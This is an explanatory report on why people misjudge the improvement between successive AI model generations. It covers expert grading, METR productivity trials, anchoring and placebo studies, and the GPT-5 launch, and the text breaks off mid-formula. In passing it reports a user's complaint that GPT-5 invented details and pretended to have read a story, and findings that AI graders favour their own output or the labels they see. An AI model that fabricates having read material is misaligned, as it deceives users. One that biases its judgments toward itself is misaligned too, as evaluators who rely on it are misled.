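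The survey drew on 16,347 questions from MMLU and a set of reasoning problems chosen to be hard for language models. Each respondent gave 15 pairs of estimates. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change someone's mind, and then asked more of those. As a result, people changed their minds more often in the survey than they would in everyday use.

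BERT predicted people's changes of mind better than larger and newer models did, which suggests that people generalise in fairly regular ways. The researchers could then estimate which questions people would trust a given model with, and check how it did on them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but the trend reversed when mistakes were serious, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

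Overestimating a model does more harm when mistakes are more serious. Suppose a correct answer gains the user 1 point and a mistake loses them c points. Handing over a task is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above c / (1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 90% when c is 9. Now suppose a new model's first answers are so good that a user expects it to get 95 of the next 100 requests right, but it gets 85 right. With c at 1, the user gains 85 − 15 = 70 points, which is less than the 90 they expected but still a good return. With c at 9, they expected to gain 95 − 45 = 50 points but end up with 85 − 135 = −50. If they had used an older model that made an obvious mistake on the first day, they would have lost nothing, because they would never have trusted it with the work.

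Nobody in the study handed over real work, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a prediction from survey answers.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by giving models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand, to the standard it expects of employees. The October 2026 edition, summarised by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

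Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the points on which Epoch AI would assess a person. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier points, and a reviewer would have sent back every task.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for the successors. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

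Anthropic's score rose by 17 points between the two editions, while OpenAI's didn't change. If Epoch AI kept the tasks and grading the same, everyday users would probably miss this kind of difference between successive models. But the test is small, with only 11 tasks. Suppose one model's lead over the other varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the average lead is then 30 / √11, or about 9 points, so a 17-point lead is just under two standard errors.

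The choice of work matters as much as the choice of grader. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a benchmark called GDPx, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on it but describes the model as bad at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a similar split for the previous pair of models within a single index. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. A mathematician and a programmer could have tested those two models carefully and recommended different ones.

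Graders also have to decide what standard the work must meet. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9. Models reached a 7, meaning useful without edits, on roughly 65% of tasks in late 2025. Their chance of a 9, or "superior", never rose above 50%, however long they had for the task. Graders who ask only whether the work is usable would miss an improvement from 7 to 9, as with the test designs that METR graded.

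### Professionals grading blind

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is probably the largest attempt to have professionals grade AI work blind. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

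Successive OpenAI models are easy to tell apart on this test. Graders judged GPT-4o's work at least as good as the human expert's in about 13% of comparisons, compared with about 39% for GPT-5 and about 71% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI says GPT-5.2 has matched the experts and thinks Claude Opus 4.6 probably does even better. Arena's visitors, by contrast, have recently ranked a version of GPT-4o above GPT-5.

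The professionals were far from unanimous. Two of them looking at the same pair agreed about 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, suppose one piece of work in each pair really is better and each grader independently picks it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which gives a q of about 82%. By this estimate, even a model whose work was always better than the human's would win only about 82% of the comparisons. Some of the disagreement is surely taste, though, and two lawyers can want different things from a brief without either being mistaken.

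Experts notice presentation too. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, at about 48%, and OpenAI noted that it stood out for qualities such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Professional graders may be right to reward a clear layout, since clients do, but anyone who wants to know which model understands more law would have to ask the graders about that separately.

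GDPval's tasks are also tidier than the work in most jobs. Epoch AI points out that AI's economic effects remained modest even as models matched the experts, and attributes this gap to testers' need for clean, self-contained tasks that they can run quickly and often. Kan and colleagues object instead to GDPval's selection of fields by their share of the economy. They think a test of the leading models should focus on work valuable enough to justify the price of using them.

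### Matching judges and tasks to the gain

A workable rule is to use tasks that the older model often fails, and judges who have shown they can tell success from failure on them. Testers can check the judges by including answers they already know to be right or wrong, which gives a direct estimate of q. If the claimed gain is a warmer tone, ordinary users are the right judges and need no such check. A gain in programming may need no human judge if software can run the code. Long, open-ended work needs specialists with time to examine it closely, as Ho did with the economic model.

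Testing a new model only on tasks the old model failed can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks. A tester runs the old model once, keeps the 50 or so tasks it failed and gives them to the new one, which solves about 25. That looks like 25 new abilities, but the old model would also have solved about 25 on a second attempt. The tester therefore has to run both models again on the selected tasks. Even then, the result applies only to hard tasks. A model that wins 78% of comparisons on those tasks may win 57% on the requests people usually make.

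Good judges are expensive. Based on the table above, 23 comparisons may be enough when the tasks are hard and the judges are good. If each comparison takes a specialist two hours, that is 46 hours of work for one field and one pair of models, and ten fields would take 460 hours. Epoch AI estimates that GDPval required hundreds of experts and probably cost millions of dollars.

AI graders are the obvious way to save money. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault when a grader is judging its own successor or a rival. Tasks can also become too easy as models improve. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch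 AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

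## Comparing felt gains with measured gains at work

At work, people usually judge a new model by how much faster or better their jobs seem to go, rather than by grading its answers against a known standard. Researchers can check these impressions by measuring uplift, the improvement in a person's results when they have access to a model. One way is to randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then compare how long tasks take with and without it.

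### When AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of this kind, which took place in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

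Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Together, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and earned $150 an hour.

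Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw gap was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had. Outside experts who knew the trial's design were even further off.

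| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without AI. By the developers' own estimates afterwards, it would take them 80 minutes with AI, but on average it would actually take 119.

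The developers weren't bad at judging time in general. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and the hours they reported gave almost the same slowdown as the screen recordings. They misjudged the difference AI made. A developer who finishes a job with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. Someone who switches from an old model to a new one has the same problem, because they don't do each job with both models.

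### Why the developers were slower, and why they didn't notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI, so they may have used it on jobs where it didn't help.
- They knew their own code very well, which left little for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in them.
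- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and often had to clean up the ones they kept.
- Much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down, so AI had no access to it.

The researchers also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for AI to respond, and they also spent time writing prompts.

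People may hold this mistaken belief because they confuse ease with speed. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If AI makes an hour of work less tiring, the hour may seem shorter. But other developers noticed no difference in effort, and the researchers list this explanation among ten they could neither confirm nor rule out.

The trial was small and its setting unusual. Becker and colleagues warn that it provides no evidence about most programmers, new or unfamiliar projects, or later models. The developers also knew when they were using AI, and several said being in an experiment led them to overuse it.

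Some of the finer-grained results can change with one developer's data. The only developer who first reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might remove the slowdown. A second developer then told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and also had more than 100 hours. Including that developer's tasks brought the estimated speedup to roughly zero.

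The trial's main limitation here is that it compared AI with no AI, rather than one model with the next. It showed that people can get the direction of a tool's effect wrong even after weeks of use, but it didn't test whether they would similarly misjudge the difference between successive models.

### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, contributing more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) estimated a change of −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

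METR calls these figures "speedup", and a negative speedup is easy to misread as a slowdown. In fact, a negative number means that the work took less time. The first trial defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so a job that takes half as long with AI has an S of −50%. The returning developers therefore took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI made people faster.

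METR considers the new estimates unreliable because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

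Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI cuts the time for six of them by 5% and for the other four by 60%. The true saving is (6 × 5% + 4 × 60%) / 10 = 27%. If the developer submits only the six tasks with the small saving, the trial measures 5%. As AI improves, people will hold back more of the tasks it speeds up most, so a trial of this design can miss much of the improvement it is meant to measure.

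Other problems added to the uncertainty. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer did none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on other tasks while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

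The two trials together give a rough measure of progress. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 for all 16 developers in the first trial to 0.82 for the ten who returned for the second. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for this fall runs from about 5% to 50%. The evidence for an improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that late-2025 AI saved time. But better models account for some unknown part of the change, because the two groups differed and the returning developers also had more practice and better software around the models.

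### What workers remember and expect

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. The workers estimated how AI changed the value of their work for three dates. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, 2 times for March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

In this survey, value means what the person, their team or their managers would find valuable, and speed means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the median answers for value in 2026 ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

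An example from METR (2026) shows why felt and measured gains differ. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time each pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, but now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
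- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours before, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gap widens as AI gets better. If a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour with it, the three gains are 67%, 200% and 124%. People who estimate AI's value by asking how long their current work would have taken by hand will therefore overstate a strong model's value more than a weak one's. This ordering of the gains assumes that people choose their tasks well, which they may not do if they misjudge how much AI helps.

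The most misleading tasks are those that people do only because AI has made them quick. METR calls them "Cadillac tasks". An academic might spend a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic's calculated speed for the week is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times the speed without AI, even if nobody needed the website.

METR doubts that the gains are as large as people report. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.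 Self-reports from AI developers need similar caution. Anthropic's staff put their median gain in output at 4 times in March 2026, while Kwa (2026) estimated from the company's code output that coding agents alone had made its researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

But exaggerated answers can still be useful for comparing generations. If people overstate every gain by the same factor, the factor cancels when one answer is divided by another. Someone who exaggerates by a factor of 1.5 would report true gains of 0.87 and 1.33 as 1.3 and 2, but the ratio is about 1.54 in both cases. If the factor stayed constant, a typical worker got about 54% more out of AI in March 2026 than a year earlier.

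The two trials give a comparable ratio of 1.19 / 0.82, or about 1.45. This is close to what workers remembered, although the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI helped them. The match is only a weak check on the workers' memories, because the interval for the trials' ratio runs from about 1.05 to 2, and the trials measured time rather than value, in a different and much smaller group of people.

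How much people exaggerate may also change from year to year. Respondents estimated all three years at once, so someone who believes that models have improved may pick a low number for 2025 to match that belief. However, the recalled figure of 1.3 roughly matches what METR's developers forecast in 2025, a 24% cut in time, which is equivalent to working 1.32 times as fast. People may therefore remember their old impressions accurately, even if those impressions were wrong. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether they still report 2 times for 2026 in hindsight.

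### Giving different people different models

A more direct way to measure progress is to give people different models at random. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) did this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who each got one of 13 language models or no AI. Their tasks, such as revising a report or analysing the results of an experiment, took about 26 minutes on average. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it 5 or higher out of 7.

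Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. The published standard error gives a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 15%, so it is fairly clear that progress saved time, but the amount is uncertain. Time fell by about 11% a year on analysis and writing tasks, and by about 5% on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a Gantt chart. The 5% drop could be due to chance. Participants used a plain chat window, so the results reflect little of the benefit of models that can operate software themselves.

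The 8% may also overstate the difference between one model and the next. Merali included the people without AI and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Part of the trend could therefore come from having AI at all. Among the people with AI, those using a model trained with ten times as much computing power took about 6% less time, but the data are too noisy to rule out no effect.

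An earlier paper with the same main title, Merali (2024), found a clearer effect in an experiment with 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in training compute made them 12.3% faster and improved their grades. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so a beginner and an expert could try the same new model and disagree about how much it had improved.

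### Why nobody could feel an 8% gain

Task times vary far more than 8% for reasons unrelated to the model. Some reports need more research than others, and some mornings have more interruptions. To see how much this matters, suppose the natural logarithms of a person's task times have a standard deviation σ of 0.5. About two-thirds of tasks then take between 0.6 and 1.65 times as long as a typical one. The number of tasks needed with each model, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, is

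n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' typical times. For an 8% saving, δ is ln(0.92), or about −0.083, and n is about 560.

| Time saved by the new model | Tasks needed with each model |
|---|---|
| 8% | about 560 |
| 20% | about 80 |
| 30% | about 31 |
| 50% | about 8 |

To have a good chance of detecting the 8% difference, a person doing 26-minute tasks would have to work full-time for about twelve weeks, switching between the models at random and timing every task. In practice, people switch once and rely on memory. After 20 tasks with each model, there is still about a 30% chance that the newer one will look slower on average.

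The same calculation helps explain the mistake developers made in METR's study. Under these assumptions, it takes about 130 tasks with AI and 130 without to detect a 19% slowdown. The whole group completed about that many, but each developer averaged only about 15 in total. Even a developer who kept careful records could not have learned much from their own tasks, so the developers had to rely on how the work felt.

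The calculation covers small savings spread over many tasks. People can notice some other improvements immediately, such as when a new model finishes a job that the old one never could.

A recent pilot suggests that the difference between two generations can be much larger on long technical work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its successor, Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

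Arena's voters, by contrast, rated these two models practically equal on everyday prompts. The pilot covered only one task, so it can't show how general the gain is, but unlike METR's earlier trials, it compares two successive models directly. To establish even a 1.8-fold gain alone, one person would need to do about eleven such jobs with each model, or more than three weeks of work, assuming the same variation in task times.

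### When a better model doesn't lead to better work

Merali also had graders score answers the models wrote without human help. Scores rose by about half a point on the seven-point scale for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People working alone averaged 3.5 on the same tasks.

People working with AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they used. They improved on what weak models would have written alone, but their work with the strongest models scored one or two points lower than the models' own. The experiment wasn't designed to explain why. Participants may have rewritten good drafts in their own way, or stopped once the work seemed good enough for the bonus.

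Someone in this experiment who tried a weak model and then a strong one might truthfully have said that their finished work was no better, but they would have been badly wrong to conclude that the models were equally capable. Self-reports and measurements of uplift both depend on what the person does with the model, so even a perfectly measured uplift can be small when the gain in capability is large.

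### Gains that depend on new habits

Part of a new model's benefit appears only when people start using it differently. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They showed each of 1,893 people a picture and gave them at least ten attempts to recreate it by describing it to a model. They assigned some people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others to its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which they were using. Software scored how closely each image matched the target, and the best fifth of participants earned a bonus.

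People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies than people with DALL-E 2, by an average of 0.0164 on the similarity score. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a random result from DALL-E 3 would beat one from DALL-E 2 only about 55% of the time. Yet people adjusted to the better model without knowing they had it. They wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably descriptive. They were also more likely to refine their last prompt than to start again.

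To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers later ran the prompts again on both models. If Q is the average score, the total gain splits into two parts:

- The gain from the model is Q(old prompts, new model) − Q(old prompts, old model), which was 0.0084.
- The gain from the prompts is Q(new prompts, new model) − Q(old prompts, new model), which was 0.0079.

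The better model and the new prompts each accounted for about half of the improvement. The added detail in the new prompts helped only when the model could use it. On DALL-E 2, the new prompts were hardly better than the old ones, and the small difference could be chance.

In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, as OpenAI's system did by default. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. Nobody told people in this group about the rewriting, so they would have had a poor impression of DALL-E 3 mostly because of GPT-4's changes.

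Jahani and colleagues studied only one pair of image models over sessions of up to 25 minutes, so the even split may not hold for chatbots. The share of the gain that comes from changes in prompting could be smaller for simple questions, which people would ask any model in much the same way. It could be larger for long jobs, since the main benefit of a better agent may be that people can hand over a whole project instead of one function, and they have to think of doing so first. Some developers in METR's second trial said they had started attempting different kinds of tasks once they had agents.

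People who paste their old prompts into a new model therefore tend to underestimate it. Many blind tests do too, because they use a fixed set of prompts, often written for earlier models. In Jahani's experiment, such a test would have measured only half of the improvement people achieved.

### When self-reports err upward and when downward

People sometimes underestimate what AI does for them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's first trial with an experiment on GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. Freelance programmers built the same simple web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%.

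The two groups' estimates were much closer together than the real effects. METR's developers thought they had saved 20% when they had lost 19%, and the freelancers guessed 35% when they had gained 56%. Perhaps people assume that a useful tool brings a moderate gain and adjust too little to what happens. They would then overestimate small gains and underestimate large ones. If this holds across model generations, people will tend to overestimate how much a minor release improves on the last model and underestimate how much a major one does, but two experiments with different tasks aren't enough to establish the pattern.

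Across research on programming, people seem to overestimate their gains more often than they underestimate them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, finds self-reported and vendor-reported gains near the top of the range and independent measurements near the bottom, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), another review, also finds more positive results when researchers ask people about productivity than when they measure it. Some of this gap arises because studies use different tasks and define productivity differently, so not all of it is error.

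People are also likely to overestimate gains when some of the extra work falls on others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers wrote code more productively, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. When programmers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and asked for revisions more often. A programmer can correctly report writing code much faster with a new model and still overestimate how much it helps the firm.

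People can be satisfied with a tool without thinking it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% of whom were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, although around 60% said it saved them less than an hour.

After the same release, one person in an office can overestimate the gain from a new model while another underestimates it. A programmer might use the model to build a dashboard nobody needed, then report a huge gain based on how long it would have taken by hand. A colleague might give the model last year's prompts, edit its answers back into a familiar style, and report no gain, even though the model could have taken over work the colleague still does by hand.

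## Removing the pull of names, promises and the last model used

People trying a new model usually know its name, have heard what the developer promised and remember the last model they used. Any of these can change their judgement, even if they test it carefully.

### Anchoring, expectation and habit

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, showed that an irrelevant number can anchor people's estimates. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among people who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

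The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The researchers proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little from the result.

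Expecting a system to be good may change how a person uses it or make them enjoy it more, as with a placebo in medicine. But someone promised expert-level performance may rate a good model harshly for falling short. Anchoring would instead pull the rating up towards the promise, so disappointment better explains a poor reception for a heavily promoted model.

People also get used to a new level of ability, and hiding the model's name does not prevent this. A model that seemed astonishing in spring may seem ordinary by autumn, although its answers are the same. The user may know exactly what it can do but no longer be impressed.

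### The same model under different names

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of version names. Each of 162 people used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4, to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, they read a page giving the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a newer, stronger model than the one they were about to use, and the rest read about an older, weaker one.

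| Description | Expected intelligence, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Newer model than the real one | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 5.33 |
| Older model than the real one | 4.79 |

Most of the effect came from making a model sound old. The small advantage of making it sound newer could be chance.

After the three tasks, the gap between the first and last groups had narrowed but not closed, although the researchers report no significance test for the remaining gap. The groups' real models also differed. The best model in a family cannot be presented as a newer one, so people who read about a newer model were using weaker models on average. If the description had stopped mattering, their ratings should, if anything, have ended up lower.

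The quality of people's finished work depended on which model they actually used, and how the model was described had no detectable effect. But the quality of the work did not predict how people's opinion of the model changed. The best predictors were whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The link with expectations is partly unsurprising, since someone who says a model exceeded their expectations will probably also raise their rating of it.

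The description also changed how people worked. On the acronyms, those who thought they were using an older model sent fewer, longer messages and built more on its suggestions. Those who thought they were using a newer one submitted answers about twice as close to the model's own wording.

The page gave a year and scores as well as a name, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. Each person also used only one model. No experiment appears to have asked people to compare two successive generations under true, false and hidden names, so nobody knows how much of a perceived gain comes from the version number.

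Labels also bias AI graders. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that they favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the score for Claude's text fell from 60% under its true name to about 18% when it was labelled as Gemini's. Replacing people with AI graders therefore doesn't remove the need to hide names.

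### Promising an AI that isn't there

In placebo studies, researchers promise people an AI that does not exist. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI would adapt the difficulty to them. The promise raised expectations in both experiments, which had 369 and 100 participants. In the second, people also rated their own performance more highly afterwards. Error rates did not change significantly in either experiment.

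A negative description may not remove the effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some participants that an AI system had made earlier users more stressed and worse at a letter-recognition task. These participants still expected to do better with the system, as did those who had heard it praised. A second study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

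However, high expectations don't always last once people use a system. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, sometimes after being told that AI was assisting it. When told this, their expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Their speed and accuracy stayed the same, and their ratings of workload and usability afterwards did not differ significantly. Yet in interviews, several described the supposedly assisted mouse as smoother or faster, and none suspected they had been deceived.

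Across these studies, a promise reliably changes what people expect, sometimes changes how they rate the experience, and rarely changes measured results. Familiarity may explain why ratings change only sometimes. People know how a mouse should feel, but they have little idea how many word puzzles they would have solved without help. Chatbot users are probably more like the puzzle solvers, particularly on work they can't check. But all three studies compared AI with no AI, so they offer only indirect evidence about successive models.

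### The launch of GPT-5

The name GPT-5 was enough to make people expect a large improvement. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent sentences and paragraphs on a wide range of topics, GPT-3 could do many tasks without retraining, and competitors took a year to catch up with GPT-4.

OpenAI had meanwhile released much of the progress since GPT-4 under other names. GPT-4.5 was the much larger model that many people had expected GPT-5 to be, but its results were disappointing. The dramatic improvement came with o1, which was announced in September 2024 and reasons at length before answering, and then with o3. Understanding AI argued that OpenAI should probably have called o1 GPT-5. OpenAI instead used the name for a relaunch of ChatGPT that combined these advances.

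Altman also promised that even free users would get the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Axios blamed years of growing promises for part of the disappointment, while Understanding AI thought the name would have caused disappointment even without any special hype. The launch doesn't show which explanation is right, because everyone encountered the name and the promises together.

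On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed eight older models from ChatGPT without notice, including GPT-4o and o3 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). An automatic switch replaced them, sending each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length. The switch was broken for much of the first day, and Altman wrote that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

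The switch was erratic even when it worked. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Mollick, who found that it treated one test problem as easy about two-thirds of the time. Mollick wrote that users sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes "one of the worst".

A faulty switch can make a better model look like a step back. Suppose the old model solves 70% of a user's hard problems, the new reasoning model solves 80% and the new fast model solves 40%. If only a third of those problems reach the reasoning model, the user sees a success rate of

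⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 40% ≈ 53%.

The user correctly reports a decline, even though the new reasoning model is better than anything they had before. The switch would have to send three-quarters of the problems to the reasoning model just to match the old model.

OpenAI soon changed the service. Altman announced on 8 August that Plus subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and by 12 August every paying user could select it. Platformer reported that the weekly limit on reasoning messages would rise to 3,000. Two people who tried "GPT-5" a week apart could therefore have used quite different services.

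Expert opinion varied as widely as the public's. Understanding AI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling the release "phenomenal" and the critic Gary Marcus calling it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Mowshowitz thought the reasoning version was a substantial improvement on o3, but that the basic version was not noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o in everyday use. In his view, many of the negative reactions could have come from people using the wrong version.

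### What people complained about

Users complained about GPT-5's ability, its manner and the loss of choice, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues paraphrase examples of each. One user said that GPT-4o had noticed symbolism and irony in their fiction, while GPT-5 invented things and pretended to have read the story. This complaint is about capability, and someone could check it by giving both models the same story several times. Another user, who found GPT-5 an eerie imitation of its former self, was complaining about its manner. A third complained that ChatGPT ignored their choice of model.

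*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted the complaints on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum from 7 to 14 August.

| Complaint | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with or hatred of a version | 598 | 12.2% |
| Removal of GPT-4o and loss of control | 552 | 11.3% |
| Lost or missing conversations | 370 | 7.6% |
| At least one of these | 1,332 | 27.2% |

Lost conversations and the removal of GPT-4o are not evidence that GPT-5 was less capable. Frustration with a version could be about its ability or its manner, so the count does not separate out complaints about capability. At least 30% of the 1,332 posts involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, compared with about 2% of ChatGPT use overall, so the forum greatly overrepresented people with emotional ties to the old model.

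Posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o show a similar mixture. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of them and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and of dependence for work in about 13%. Some people had spent a long time learning the old model's quirks and building their work around it, so replacing it was disruptive for them even if the new model was better. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger collection of 57,419 posts and found slightly more posts about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness than about experiences with GPT-4o.

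Even complaints about manner can be wrong about what changed. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", but the title of *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, disputes that they lost empathy. In blind tests, people's preferences split almost evenly between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Users who missed GPT-4o could still be right that it suited them better, since empathy is only one part of a model's manner.

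### Small steps and three verdicts

Frequent releases make progress harder to see. If a 25-fold gain in time horizon arrives in eight equal steps, each step multiplies the horizon by the eighth root of 25, or about 1.5. With METR's curve and β equal to 1, the chance of completing a task is

p = r / (1 + r),

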